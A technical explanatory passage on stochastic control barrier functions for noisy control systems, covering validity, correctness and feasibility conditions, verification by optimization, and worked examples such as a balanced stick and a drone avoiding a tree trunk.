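# Correctness and Feasibility Conditions for Stochastic Control Barrier Functions

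## Noisy control systems, safe sets and barrier functions

A control barrier function is a tool from control theory for keeping a machine out of states in which it could do harm. It assigns a number to each state, and the machine stays inside a safe region as long as the controller keeps that number at or above zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys uses in cars, teams of robots, quadrotors and walking robots.

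A stochastic control barrier function serves the same purpose for a system subject to random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty air. No controller can fully determine how the number changes in such a system, so the condition applies to the number's expected rate of change. The method gives a guarantee only if the function is valid, which roughly means that every state with a non-negative number is safe and that, at every such state, some control within the machine's physical limits satisfies the condition.

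### The system and its noise

Write x for the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and u for the control, the list of numbers that the controller picks at each moment. The state moves according to a stochastic differential equation:

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + V dW

The term f(x) is the system's motion when the control u is zero, the matrix g(x) describes how strongly each control acts at the current state, and V dW is the noise. Engineers call the system control-affine because u enters only through the term g(x)u, which is linear in u. The controller must choose u from an allowed set U, which can reflect limits such as a motor's maximum torque. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) describes such limits as a polytope, a flat-sided region defined by linear inequalities.

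W is Brownian motion, the standard model of a disturbance that acts continuously and without memory. It starts at zero. Its change over a time t is Gaussian with mean zero and variance t, and its changes over separate stretches of time are independent. Its path is continuous but has no derivative anywhere, so the equation uses small changes dx instead of the velocity dx/dt. Strictly, the equation is shorthand for an integral equation. Over a short time dt, W typically changes by about √dt, which is far more than dt when dt is small. In a hundredth of a time unit, for example, it typically changes by about a tenth.

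The matrix V sets how strongly each noise source affects each part of the state. Zhang, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Neural Control Barrier Functions*, keep V constant, while Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, lets it vary with the state. The formulas below have the same form either way. Both papers assume that the equation has a strong solution, meaning a continuous state path determined by the starting point and the noise.

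The safe set consists of the states with h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a function the designer writes down from the task, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. The barrier function B is usually a different function, and the set where it is non-negative, D = {x : B(x) ≥ 0}, is usually smaller than the safe set. D is meant to exclude states that are safe now but from which the system cannot stay safe. For example, a car heading towards a wall ten metres away at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time.

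A system with a single state variable is enough to show most of what follows:

dx = (ax + u) dt + s dW, with a = 1 and s = 0.3

The safe set is |x| ≤ 1, where h(x) = 1 − x² is nonnegative. We can think of x as the tilt of a stick balanced on a moving hand. When a > 0, the system is unstable, and without control or noise a deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.9 in about 2.2 time units. The candidate barrier function is B(x) = r² − x² with r = 0.9, so D is the interval from −0.9 to 0.9. For now, u can be any real number.

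### The barrier condition without noise

Suppose first that V = 0. The chain rule gives the rate at which B changes along the motion, dB/dt = ∇B·(f + gu), where ∇B is the gradient, the list of B's slopes in each coordinate direction. In the 1940s Nagumo showed that such a system can never leave D if and only if dB/dt is at least zero at every point of the boundary, where B = 0. The theorem needs the gradient of B to be non-zero on the boundary, a requirement that Ames and colleagues state in the 2019 survey but left out of the 2016 paper. Without this requirement, the boundary condition does not guarantee that the state stays in D. For example, if B = x³ and the state moves steadily left, with dx/dt = −1, then dB/dt = −3x² is zero at x = 0, so the condition holds even though the state leaves D.

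A condition on the boundary alone is awkward for designing controllers, since it leaves the control free until the last instant and then may require an abrupt change. Earlier work on barrier functions therefore imposed dB/dt ≥ 0 throughout D. That is safe but much too strict, because B may then never decrease at all, and a state in the middle of D can never move towards the edge even when it has plenty of room. The modern condition is a compromise:

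dB/dt ≥ −α(B), where α is increasing and α(0) = 0

B may fall quickly far inside D, where it is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. Ames and colleagues prove that this keeps the state in D by noting that α(B) = 0 on the boundary, so the inequality reduces to Nagumo's. For the common choice α(B) = kB, this also follows directly, because dB/dt ≥ −kB implies that B·e^(kt) never decreases. B at time t is therefore at least B(0)e^(−kt), which is always positive if B(0) is positive. The constant k is the decay rate, and a larger k gives the controller more freedom in the interior.

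In the balancing example without noise and with k = 1, B = 0.56 at x = 0.5. The condition becomes −2x(x + u) ≥ −0.56, or u ≤ 0.06, so the controller may let the stick drift outwards and even push it slightly in that direction. The older condition would require u ≤ −0.5. At the edge, x = 0.9, both conditions require u ≤ −0.9.

We lose little by adopting the modern condition. Ames and colleagues show in the survey that if D is closed and bounded, with a non-zero gradient on its boundary, and some controller keeps the state inside it, then B satisfies the condition for a suitable α. If the inequality also holds outside D, where B and α(B) are negative, then B must increase there, so a state that a modelling error has pushed out of D moves back towards it.

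### What noise adds

Because noise leaves the path of x without a derivative, we track the expected rate of change of B rather than its ordinary one. This expected rate is the infinitesimal generator AB(x), defined as the average change in B over a time t, starting from x, divided by t, in the limit as t goes to zero.

To compute it for the example, we can ignore the drift and replace the noise over a short time dt with a coin toss that moves x to x + s√dt or x − s√dt with equal chance. The two possible values of x² are then x² + 2xs√dt + s²dt and x² − 2xs√dt + s²dt. The middle terms cancel in the average, so B = r² − x² falls on average by s²dt, even though the average of x does not change. This happens because Brownian steps are of size √dt, so their squares add up in proportion to time. If the steps were of size dt, their squares would be negligible.

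Itô's formula, the chain rule for noisy systems, puts this in general form. Expand B to second order, so that dB = ∇B·dx + ½ dxᵀH dx, where H is the matrix of B's second derivatives. Substitute the equation for dx and keep only terms of order dt or larger. Products of the noise with itself average to dt, and everything else in the second-order term is too small to count. The result is

dB = [∇B·(f + gu) + ½ tr(VᵀHV)] dt + ∇B·V dW

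where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last term has mean zero, so the bracket is the generator:

AB = ∇B·(f + gu) + ½ tr(VᵀHV)

The first part is the deterministic rate again. The second measures how B curves in the directions in which the noise shakes the state. Where B curves downwards like a dome, random shaking lowers it on average; where it curves upwards, shaking raises it; where it is a straight slope, the two sides cancel. For the example ∇B = −2x and H = −2, and therefore

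AB = −2x(ax + u) − s²

Substituting the numbers gives −2x(x + u) − 0.09. At x = 0 this equals −0.09 for any u, because B is flat at its peak and u has no first-order effect on it there.

The formula contains second derivatives, so B must have them. For example, B = 1 − |x| has a corner at zero. If the state starts there with no drift and noise of scale s, the average of |x| after time t is s√(2t/π), so B has dropped by that much on average. This drop divided by t grows without bound as t shrinks, so the generator does not exist at the corner. Zhang and colleagues require B to be a function for which the limit defining the generator exists, and note that twice-differentiable functions qualify. Piecewise-linear networks can have corners like this one, so they need separate treatment.

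The stochastic barrier condition replaces dB/dt with the generator, giving AB(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0. Clark uses the special case α(B) = B. In the example, the condition at the edge of D tightens from u ≤ −0.9 without noise to u ≤ −0.95 with it. The extra 0.05 offsets the average loss that the curvature causes.

Satisfying the stochastic barrier condition does not guarantee that the state stays in the safe set. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) consider the system dx = (u₀ + u)dt + c dw, where u₀ is a given controller, u is a correction, and the state has to stay above a fixed level. Their barrier function is the state's height above that level. This function is linear, so its second derivative is zero and the noise adds nothing to the generator. The correction that works without noise therefore satisfies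 the stochastic condition too, but the state can still escape. Near the boundary, a finite inward push moves the state by an amount proportional to dt, while the noise moves it by an amount proportional to √dt, so the noise has the larger effect over short enough times. To keep the state inside with certainty, the noise generally has to vanish at the boundary or the control has to grow without limit as the state approaches it. If the noise does not vanish at the boundary and the controls are bounded, the condition generally gives only a probability of staying safe, which has to be calculated separately.

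### The safety filter

A barrier function does not determine what the machine should do, only which controls are acceptable at each state. The usual way to use one is to let another controller pursue the task and correct it when necessary. Let u_ref be the action that this reference controller proposes. The safety filter applies the solution of

minimize ‖u − u_ref‖² over u in U, subject to AB(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

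The objective is quadratic, and the constraint is linear in u because the system is control-affine and the noise term does not contain u. If U is a polytope, the problem is therefore a quadratic program, which computers solve very fast. Ames and colleagues mention related programs running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars. If U places no limits on u, the solution has a closed form. If u_ref satisfies the inequality, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter moves it along gᵀ∇B, the direction in which B rises fastest per unit of control, just far enough to reach equality.

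Suppose the balancing example has a bad reference controller that always proposes u = 0.5, a constant push to the right. With k = 1 and the noise on, the condition becomes 2xu ≤ 0.72 − 3x². At x = 0.3, any u up to 0.75 is acceptable, so the filter leaves the push unchanged. At x = 0.5, the limit is −0.03, so the filter cancels the push almost exactly. At x = 0.9, the filter replaces it with u = −0.95, a strong push to the left.

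Designers can add goals other than safety to the same program. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) treats settling at a target as a soft constraint, which the program may violate for a penalty, and keeps the barrier inequality as a hard constraint.

In the noiseless case, Ames and colleagues show that any controller that satisfies the barrier inequality and is Lipschitz continuous in the state keeps the system in D. The proof doesn't depend on how u_ref was chosen, so it can be a hand-tuned rule or a neural network that nobody understands. The same is true of the probabilistic guarantee for noisy systems. Both guarantees do depend on the system model and on B. If D contains an unsafe state, the filter can steer the machine into it while satisfying every constraint. If no allowed control meets the inequality at some state, the program has no solution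 there and the filter has no output.

### Why barrier functions are learned, and why learning is not enough

A parabola works as B in the balancing example, but nobody can guess B for a robot arm among obstacles, so engineers have looked for ways to compute it. The classical method is sum-of-squares optimization. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, and a computer can search for such a decomposition efficiently. It can therefore search for a B that meets the barrier conditions, and the decomposition it finds proves that B meets them. But the method needs a polynomial model of the system, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it scales badly to systems with many state variables and does not apply directly to robots whose models are neural networks.

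A neural barrier function is a network that takes the state x as input and returns B(x), with weights trained to satisfy the barrier conditions. Networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, and the system need not be polynomial, but training does not prove that the conditions hold.

*Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to certify that a noiseless system with uncertain parameters avoids unsafe states and reaches a goal. Training draws states at random and penalizes the network wherever a required condition fails or holds by less than a small margin. At run time, a quadratic program uses the trained network to adjust an ordinary controller's commands. In simulations that included car tracking, drone flight and a satellite rendezvous, the method matched or beat robust model predictive control,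 which plans ahead by repeated optimization, while using at most a tenth of the computation.

But the penalty acts only at the sampled states. When Dawson and colleagues plotted slices of the state space, the decrease condition held at most points and failed slightly at a few scattered ones. They argue from the theory of "almost Lyapunov functions" that such patches cause only temporary overshoots, and that certifying a smaller region can allow for them. They also concede that good simulation results do not replace rigorous verification. That seems right to me for their setting, and verification matters more under noise, which can carry the state into any such patch of D, however small.

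Their filter can also relax the barrier inequality, with a large penalty, so that the program always has a solution. At a state where no control satisfies the inequality, the machine still receives a command, but without a guarantee.

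## The definition of a valid function and the correctness requirement

Zhang and colleagues define validity for smooth neural barrier functions, meaning networks whose neurons apply smooth functions such as tanh. They build the definition in two steps, first for stochastic barrier functions in general and then for neural ones. Put together, B is valid if it meets three conditions for some constant k > 0:

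1. AB(x) exists at every state (smoothness).
2. h(x) ≥ 0 at every x in D (correctness).
3. At every x in D, some u in U satisfies AB(x) + kB(x) ≥ 0 (feasibility).

The printed second step is scrambled. It attaches "for every x in D" to correctness and "x is in the safe set" to feasibility, so the correctness condition contains no claim about x. But the sentence before it describes correctness as D lying inside the safe set, and the sentence after it requires both conditions at every state of D. The version above follows those two sentences.

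Zhang and colleagues require B to be continuously differentiable and its generator AB to exist. Continuous differentiability does not guarantee that the generator exists. For example, B = 1 − |x|^(3/2) has a continuous slope, but when the process starts at x = 0, noise lowers the average value of B by an amount proportional to t^(3/4), so AB(0) does not exist. The same failure occurs at the corner of 1 − |x|. Networks built from tanh avoid this problem because they have derivatives of every order.

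The general definition also requires B to be non-negative on D and negative elsewhere. Every function meets this requirement, because D is defined as the set where B is non-negative. The only real restriction here is that D must also be a subset of the safe set.

The constant k must be the same at every state. If it could vary, feasibility would be trivial in the interior of D, because wherever B is positive, a large enough k satisfies the inequality with any control.

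### How other definitions differ

Earlier definitions do not allow D to be smaller than the safe set. Clark uses h itself as the barrier function. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) requires B to be non-negative on the whole safe set and negative outside it. In both cases D equals the safe set, so correctness holds automatically.

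The drawback is that the controller must then meet the barrier condition all the way to the edge of the safe set. Suppose the balancing example has k = 1 and the control limit |u| ≤ 1. The function B = 1 − x², whose D is the whole safe set, requires u ≤ −1.045 at x = 1, which is beyond the control limit. The smaller set with r = 0.9 requires only u ≤ −0.95 at its edge. A smaller D can therefore make an infeasible barrier function feasible, but correctness then requires a proof.

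The definitions also disagree about where the inequality must hold. Clark requires it only where h(x) > 0, which excludes the boundary, and sets no limits on u. *SafeSpace* (2026), which treats noiseless systems with limited controls, requires it at every state of D. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025), also for noiseless systems, requires it on a slightly larger open set containing D. Wang and colleagues do not specify where it must hold, and neither do Zhang and colleagues in their general definition. Read literally, these two definitions would require it on the whole state space, but the conditions Zhang and colleagues use for training specify D.

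The choice of range can decide whether a function counts as valid. Take B = 0.81 − x² with k = 1 again:

- With |u| ≤ 1, the inequality is solvable for |x| up to about 0.926. That covers D and a slightly larger open set, but not the whole line.
- With |u| ≤ 0.95, it is solvable exactly for |x| ≤ 0.9. B is still valid under the three conditions above, but it fails the definition in *CPED-NCBFs*, because every open set containing D includes states beyond 0.9.

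Leaving out the boundary makes a difference when controls are unlimited. Consider the noiseless system dx/dt = 1 + (1 − x)u with h = 1 − x. For every x < 1, the inequality with k = 1 has the solution u = 1 − 1/(1 − x), and under this control the state approaches 1 without reaching it. The required control grows without limit in magnitude as x approaches 1. At x = 1 the control has no effect, the state moves right at speed 1, and the inequality has no solution. If U is closed and bounded and all the functions are continuous, an inequality that has a solution throughout the interior also has one at every boundary point that is a limit of interior states.

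A guarantee about how long the state stays in D concerns the path only until it leaves D, so the inequality should be required only on D. Requiring it outside D as well adds a pull back towards D after an exit, which is a separate benefit.

Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter definition to get a better probability bound. It drops α and requires that some control make AB(x) ≥ 0. The balancing example fails this requirement at x = 0, where AB = −0.09 for every control. Any B with a rounded peak inside D also fails if the noise moves the state in a direction in which the peak curves downwards.

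### Correctness and how to test it

Correctness means that D lies inside the safe set, so every state with B(x) ≥ 0 has h(x) ≥ 0. Equivalently, B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state (h(x) < 0). The inequality on B is strict because states with B(x) = 0 belong to D.

Correctness is a geometric relation between two functions, B and h. Neither form of the requirement involves the system's motion, noise or controls, so correctness stays the same if the noise doubles or a motor weakens. Methods for checking it in noiseless systems therefore apply unchanged to stochastic ones.

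Zhang and colleagues use the second form in training, where they sample unsafe states and penalize the network wherever B is not negative. For verification they use the first form, as an optimization problem:

minimize h(x) over x, subject to B(x) ≥ 0

If the minimum is negative, D contains an unsafe state, and the minimizing x is a counterexample to the correctness of B. If the minimum is zero or more, B is correct. This result is reliable only if the solver has found the global minimum, since a local minimum can be positive while the objective is negative elsewhere in D.

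Maximizing B over the unsafe states instead is awkward because the unsafe set h(x) < 0 does not include its boundary, so the maximum may not exist. In the balancing example with B = 1 − x², B approaches zero as x approaches 1 from above, but it is negative at every unsafe state. B is therefore correct, but a solver would report a largest value of about zero, which is hard to distinguish from a violation.

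In the balancing example, the test is to minimize 1 − x² over |x| ≤ r. The minimum is 1 − r², at x = r and x = −r, so B is correct exactly when r ≤ 1. For r = 0.9 the minimum is 0.19. For r = 1.1 it is −0.21, and every state with 1 < |x| ≤ 1.1 is a counterexample.

To ensure the strict inequality, one of Zhang and colleagues' training methods requires B ≤ −δ on unsafe states, where δ is a small positive number. This condition is slightly stronger than correctness because it keeps D from touching the edge of the unsafe set. The function with r = 1 is correct but violates the condition for every δ, while the function with r = 0.9 satisfies it for any δ up to 0.19.

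### An obstacle in the plane

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, use a drone that must avoid a tree trunk as one of their noiseless test cases. The trunk is a disc of radius 0.2 around the origin. If we leave out the drone's heading, the safe set is given by h(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.04. Suppose that D is a disc of radius R around the point (1, 0), so that

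B(x) = R² − (x₁ − 1)² − x₂²

The trunk's nearest point to the centre of D is 0.8 away, so B is correct exactly when R ≤ 0.8. The table compares the minimum of h over D with its minimum on the boundary of D.

| R | Smallest h in D | Smallest h on the boundary | Position of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | clear of the trunk |
| 0.9 | −0.03 | −0.03 | overlaps the trunk |
| 1.1 | −0.04 | −0.03 | covers the trunk's centre |
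| 1.3 | −0.04 | 0.05 | contains the whole trunk |

At R = 0.9, D includes part of the trunk, and the test returns the point (0.1, 0) as a counterexample. At R = 1.3, D contains the whole trunk, and its boundary lies entirely in open air. Checking only the boundary gives 0.05, the same value as for R = 0.7, and accepts a barrier function that lets the drone fly into the tree.

This matters because boundary checks are common. After stating the test over all of D, Zhang and colleagues describe a counterexample as an unsafe state with B = 0. The 2023 paper by Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues likewise defines correctness over all of D, but the optimization problems that it solves look for unsafe states only where B = 0. (The sentence under the relevant problem also swaps the verdicts. A negative minimum means unsafe.)

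The 2023 paper uses the shortcut because its networks are piecewise linear and the verifier has to examine the linear pieces one at a time. Checking only the pieces that meet the boundary greatly reduces the computation. *SEEV* (2024) reduces it further by training the network to have fewer pieces there. In a noiseless system, checking the boundary is enough to establish, by Nagumo's theorem, that some control keeps the state in D, but it is not enough to establish correctness.

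If B is continuous and no unsafe state has B = 0, the gap can be closed by evaluating B at one state in each connected piece of the unsafe set. B cannot change sign within a piece without passing through zero, so if it is negative at one state, it is negative on the whole piece. The trunk is a single piece, so evaluating B at its centre is enough. B(0, 0) = R² − 1 is −0.51 for R = 0.7 and 0.69 for R = 1.3, so this evaluation distinguishes the two cases. It also rules out a constant function such as B = 1, for which D contains every state and has no boundary to check.

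A boundary check can also miss a stray component, meaning a piece of D that is separate from the rest. Suppose that training has left a bump in B outside the safe set of the balancing example:

B(x) = (0.81 − x²)((x − 1.5)² − 0.01)

This function is positive between −0.9 and 0.9 and again between 1.4 and 1.6, and every state in the second interval is unsafe. The states with B = 0 include 1.4 and 1.6, so a complete search of the boundary finds the violation. But a local search that starts in the first interval finds only −0.9 and 0.9, where h = 0.19, and reports no violation.

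The stray component is harmless as long as the state starts in the main interval and stays in D, since a continuous path cannot jump the gap. It becomes dangerous once noise carries the state out. At x = 1.3, B increases with x, so a filter that enforces the inequality there with k = 1 pushes the state towards the unsafe piece instead of back to the middle.

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues tested correctness on four small networks with one hidden layer each, two for the drone and two for the Darboux system, a standard benchmark with two state variables. For each system, they trained one network fully and stopped the other early, after three epochs (passes through the training data) for Darboux and five for the drone. The fully trained networks passed. The other two failed, and plots show their boundaries cutting into the unsafe region. The experiment shows that the check can detect a leak,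 but it doesn't measure how often fully trained networks leak, because the failures came from networks whose training was deliberately cut short.

### Empty and undersized sets

The function B = −1 is smooth, and its D is empty. It is correct and feasible because D contains no state that could violate either condition. It therefore meets the definition of a valid function, but it guarantees nothing, since D contains no state for the system to start from. A training procedure that only penalizes violations can drift towards this solution, because lowering B everywhere removes counterexamples to both correctness and feasibility.

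*CPED-NCBFs* excludes the case by assuming that D has a non-empty interior, which also rules out functions such as B = −x², whose D is a single point. But a tiny D still satisfies this assumption. In the balancing example with r = 0.01, the noise alone typically moves the state by the distance from centre to edge in about a thousandth of a time unit.

Zhang and colleagues therefore add a condition on where D must be. The designer chooses a set of safe initial states, and B must be non-negative on all of them. If the stick in the balancing example may start anywhere with |x| ≤ 0.5, this requires r ≥ 0.5, while correctness requires r ≤ 1. Together, the two conditions rule out the trivial solutions that each allows alone. We can test the new condition by checking that the minimum of B over the initial states, here r² − 0.25, is non-negative.

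Other work states the same two conditions with different signs. *BarrierBench* (2025), a benchmark that asks language models to find barrier functions, requires B ≤ 0 on the initial set and B > 0 on the unsafe set. Without the first requirement, a model could satisfy the sign conditions of every problem by answering B = 1.

In the notation of this section, an initial state with B = 0 is allowed, but it lies on the boundary and has no useful safety guarantee, because the probability bound that Zhang and colleagues use is proportional to B at the starting state and is therefore zero there. For this reason, one of their training methods penalizes the network whenever B falls below a small positive number on the initial set, not just below zero.

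*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) defines a barrier function B for discrete-time systems that is never negative, is at least 1 on unsafe states and is at most η on initial states. A smaller η gives a higher guaranteed probability of safety, so the initial condition measures how far inside the safe region the system starts, not only whether it starts there.

Even with an initial set, a function whose D barely covers the initial states is as valid as one whose D covers most of the safe set, although the function with the smaller D may restrict the machine far more.

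### The edge of the modelled state space

A network's training data and verification cover only the region X, often a box, that the designer has chosen to model. Zhang and colleagues define the unsafe states as the states of X with h(x) < 0, so nothing outside X counts as unsafe. If D reaches the edge of X, the state can leave X while B is still positive, and the correctness test will not detect this.

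In the extreme case where we model the balancing example only on the interval from −1 to 1, X contains no unsafe states, so every r passes, including r = 5. With r = 5, the function equals 24 at x = 1, and with k = 1 the barrier condition permits a rightward push of almost 11, so the filter would let the stick fall over.

One remedy is to treat everything outside the model as unsafe. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026), a software toolbox for discrete-time systems, starts from a bounded safe set and requires the unsafe-state condition at every point outside it. The verification algorithm in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also needs a bounded safe set.

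In continuous time, a weaker condition is sufficient, namely that B is negative everywhere on the boundary of X. A continuous path that starts in D must then cross B = 0 before it reaches the boundary, so it leaves D before it leaves X. A discrete-time system can jump over the boundary, so the toolbox has to cover everything beyond it.

The initial set can make even the weaker condition impossible to meet. In Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues' version of the Darboux benchmark, X is the square from −2 to 2 in both variables, and the initial states have x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. Some initial states therefore lie on the edge x₂ = 2, so D touches that edge for any B that is non-negative on the initial set. The drone's initial set also touches the edge of its box.

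The Darboux system's initial set touches the edge of the box. Without noise this is harmless, because x₂ falls at a rate of at least 3 at the starting states and the state moves inwards. If noise acts on x₂, a state that starts on the edge still crosses it almost immediately. Anyone who adds noise to this benchmark has to enlarge the box or shrink the initial set first.

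## Feasibility: when a control satisfying the barrier condition exists

Feasibility requires that at every state of D some allowed control satisfy the barrier condition. To test this, we separate the part of the condition that the control can change from the part that it cannot:

λ(x)u + ξ(x) ≥ 0, where λ = ∇B·g and ξ = ∇B·f + ½ tr(VᵀHV) + α(B)

λ is a row of numbers, one per control, each giving the rate at which B rises per unit of that control. ξ is the expected rate of change of B with all controls at zero, plus the rate of fall α(B) that the condition permits. In the balancing example, λ = −2x and ξ = kr² − s² − (2a + k)x².

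### Unlimited controls

Suppose first that u can be any real vector. If λ is non-zero at x, the control u = −ξλᵀ/‖λ‖² makes λu equal to −ξ, so the inequality holds with equality for any ξ. If λ = 0, the inequality does not depend on u and becomes ξ ≥ 0. B is therefore feasible exactly when ξ ≥ 0 at every state of D where λ = 0.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into an optimization problem:

minimize ξ(x) over x, subject to B(x) ≥ 0 and λ(x) = 0

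A negative minimum gives a counterexample. If λ is non-zero everywhere in D, there is nothing to search and B is feasible.

When ξ is negative, the control in the proof is also the smallest one that works, with length |ξ|/‖λ‖. This length grows without limit as the state approaches a counterexample, so a safety filter may need to apply very large forces at states that formally pass the test.

### Limited controls

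Let U be the set of controls u with Au ≤ b, where each row is one limit. For example, a scalar control with |u| ≤ ū needs two rows, u ≤ ū and −u ≤ ū. The barrier condition is feasible at state x if some u in U also satisfies −λu ≤ ξ.

Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, says when such a u exists. Either the inequalities have a common solution, or some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction. Here a contradiction consists of a number y₀ ≥ 0 and a list z ≥ 0, with one entry per row of A, such that

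zᵀA = y₀λ and zᵀb + y₀ξ < 0

If such numbers exist, no control satisfies both the limits and the barrier condition. Any u within the limits gives y₀λu = zᵀAu ≤ zᵀb < −y₀ξ, so y₀(λu + ξ) is negative and u violates the barrier condition. Conversely, by the lemma, such numbers exist whenever no control satisfies both.

If U is not empty, y₀ cannot be zero, because z alone would then show that the limits contradict one another. We can therefore divide through by y₀ and set it to 1. The test is then that, at every x in D,

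min { bᵀz : z ≥ 0, Aᵀz = λᵀ } + ξ ≥ 0

Linear-programming duality gives the same result because this minimum equals the largest value of λu over U. If no z meets the constraints, λu has no upper bound on U, so a control satisfying the barrier condition exists at that state.

Zhang and colleagues search over x and y = (y₀, z) for a negative value of zᵀb + y₀ξ. The first posted version of their paper has inconsistent signs in these formulas and gives y too few entries. The signs here come from rearranging the barrier condition and agree with the paper's rule that a negative minimum means unsafe. The search allows y = 0, which gives the value zero, and doubling y doubles the value, so the minimum is either zero or minus infinity. Setting y₀ = 1 avoids this, and the minimum then measures the margin that the best control leaves in the barrier condition at the worst state.

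Often each control has its own limit, |uᵢ| ≤ ūᵢ. The best choice then pushes every control to its limit in the direction that raises B, and the test needs no optimization over u or z:

Σ |λᵢ| ūᵢ + ξ ≥ 0

For a thruster that can point in any direction with total force at most ū, the sum becomes ‖λ‖ū.

In the balancing example with k = 1 and ū = 0.9, the edge state x = 0.9 has λ = −1.8 and ξ = −1.71. The test gives 1.62 − 1.71 = −0.09, so the state is a counterexample. Its z is (0, 1.8), which puts all the weight on the limit −u ≤ 0.9. Raising ū to 1 changes the result to 0.09, so the state passes.

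### The condition at the peak of B

If D is closed and bounded and B is positive somewhere in it, B reaches its maximum at an interior point. The gradient vanishes there, so λ = 0 and the drift term ∇B·f is zero as well. What remains is

ξ = ½ tr(VᵀHV) + α(B)

Without noise, ξ = α(B), which is positive, so the peak always passes. With noise, the first term is zero or negative, because B curves downwards at a maximum. The allowance α(B) must make up for it, and no control can help, however strong. For α(B) = kB, this sets a lower limit on k:

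k ≥ −tr(VᵀHV) / (2B), evaluated at the peak

Multiplying B by a positive constant does not change this limit. Only curvature in directions that the noise shakes counts towards it.

The same requirement applies at every local maximum in D, including low and sharp ones. This matters for neural barrier functions, because a training error too small to see in B can be large in its second derivative. Suppose that training adds a ripple to the parabola of the balancing example:

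B(x) = 0.81 − x² + 0.001 cos(200x)

The ripple changes B by at most 0.001, but it lowers the second derivative at x = 0 by 40. With k = 1, ξ there falls from 0.72 to about −1.08, so B is infeasible. Without noise, the peak would still satisfy the barrier condition.

A larger k makes the peak condition easier to meet but lowers the probability of safety that the barrier condition guarantees. The probabilistic definition in Nishimura and Hoshino instead exempts the peak. It imposes its inequality only where the barrier function B is at or below a chosen level μ, and above that level the control only has to be continuous. It is stricter near the edge, where B must rise on average by a positive margin, but a control can often achieve this. In the balancing example with |u| ≤ 1, some control makes AB positive at every state of D with |x| ≥ 0.05, so only a narrow strip in the middle needs the exemption.

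### Both conditions in the balancing example

In the balancing example, λ is zero only at x = 0, where ξ = kr² − s². Without control limits, B is therefore feasible exactly when k ≥ s²/r² ≈ 0.111. The reciprocal, r²/s² = 9, is the average time the noise alone would take to carry the state from the centre of D to its edge.

Violating this limit even slightly produces a counterexample. With k = 0.1, ξ is −0.009 at x = 0. The condition already requires u ≤ −4.5 at x = 0.001 and u ≥ 4.5 at x = −0.001, so the filter would push hard in opposite directions on either side of x = 0, a state that is as safe as any. If |u| ≤ 1, the infeasible states are those with |x| below about 0.0045. They make up half a percent of D, so a test at a few hundred random states could easily miss them.

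With the limit |u| ≤ ū, the test becomes

2ū|x| + kr² − s² − (2a + k)x² ≥ 0 for all |x| ≤ r

As a function of |x|, the left side curves downwards, so it is smallest at one of the two ends, |x| = 0 or |x| = r. The centre gives k ≥ s²/r² again. At the edge B is zero, so k drops out, and the condition is

ū ≥ ar + s²/(2r) = 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95

B is feasible exactly when both inequalities hold, so neither a large k nor a strong motor can make up for a shortfall in the other.

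The previous choice of r = 0.9 is one of many, and the table shows how both requirements change with the size of D.

| r | Least k | Least control limit | Least control limit without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.045 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.21 | 2.04 | 0.424 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

Without noise, a designer with a weak motor can always shrink D until the motor is strong enough. With noise, shrinking D helps only down to r = s/√(2a), about 0.21. Below that, the curvature term grows faster than the drift term shrinks, so no parabola of this kind is feasible if the control limit is under s√(2a), about 0.424.

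Noise that is stronger than the model assumes can also make the barrier condition infeasible. If s doubles to 0.6, the set with r = 0.9 needs a control limit of 1.1, so ū = 1 is no longer enough.

The least control limit and the least k also depend on the shape of B, even when D stays the same. For a system without drift, Nishimura and Hoshino use a sine arch over the safe interval and continue it with straight lines outside. The corresponding function here is B = cos(πx/2r) inside D. Its second derivative is zero at the edge of D, so the least control limit falls from 0.95 to 0.9, the noiseless value. The least k rises from 0.111 to about 0.137 because, relative to its height, the arch curves more sharply at its peak than the parabola does.

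### From a control at each state to a working controller

Feasibility means that a suitable control exists at each state separately. This alone guarantees neither a controller, which is a rule u(x) for all states, nor a solution to the system's equation under that rule.

Many definitions, including the general one in Zhang and colleagues, require only that the supremum (least upper bound) of AB + α(B) over U be at least zero. This does not quite guarantee that some control satisfies the barrier condition, because there may be no control that attains the supremum. In the balancing example, if the allowed controls are those with |u| < 0.95, the supremum at x = 0.9 is exactly zero, but every allowed control gives a negative value. This cannot happen for sets of the form Au ≤ b, because a linear function that is bounded above on such a set attains its maximum there.

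Jumps in the control are a more serious problem. Without control limits, the safety filter's output where λ is non-zero is

u*(x) = u_ref + max(0, −(λu_ref + ξ)) λᵀ/‖λ‖²

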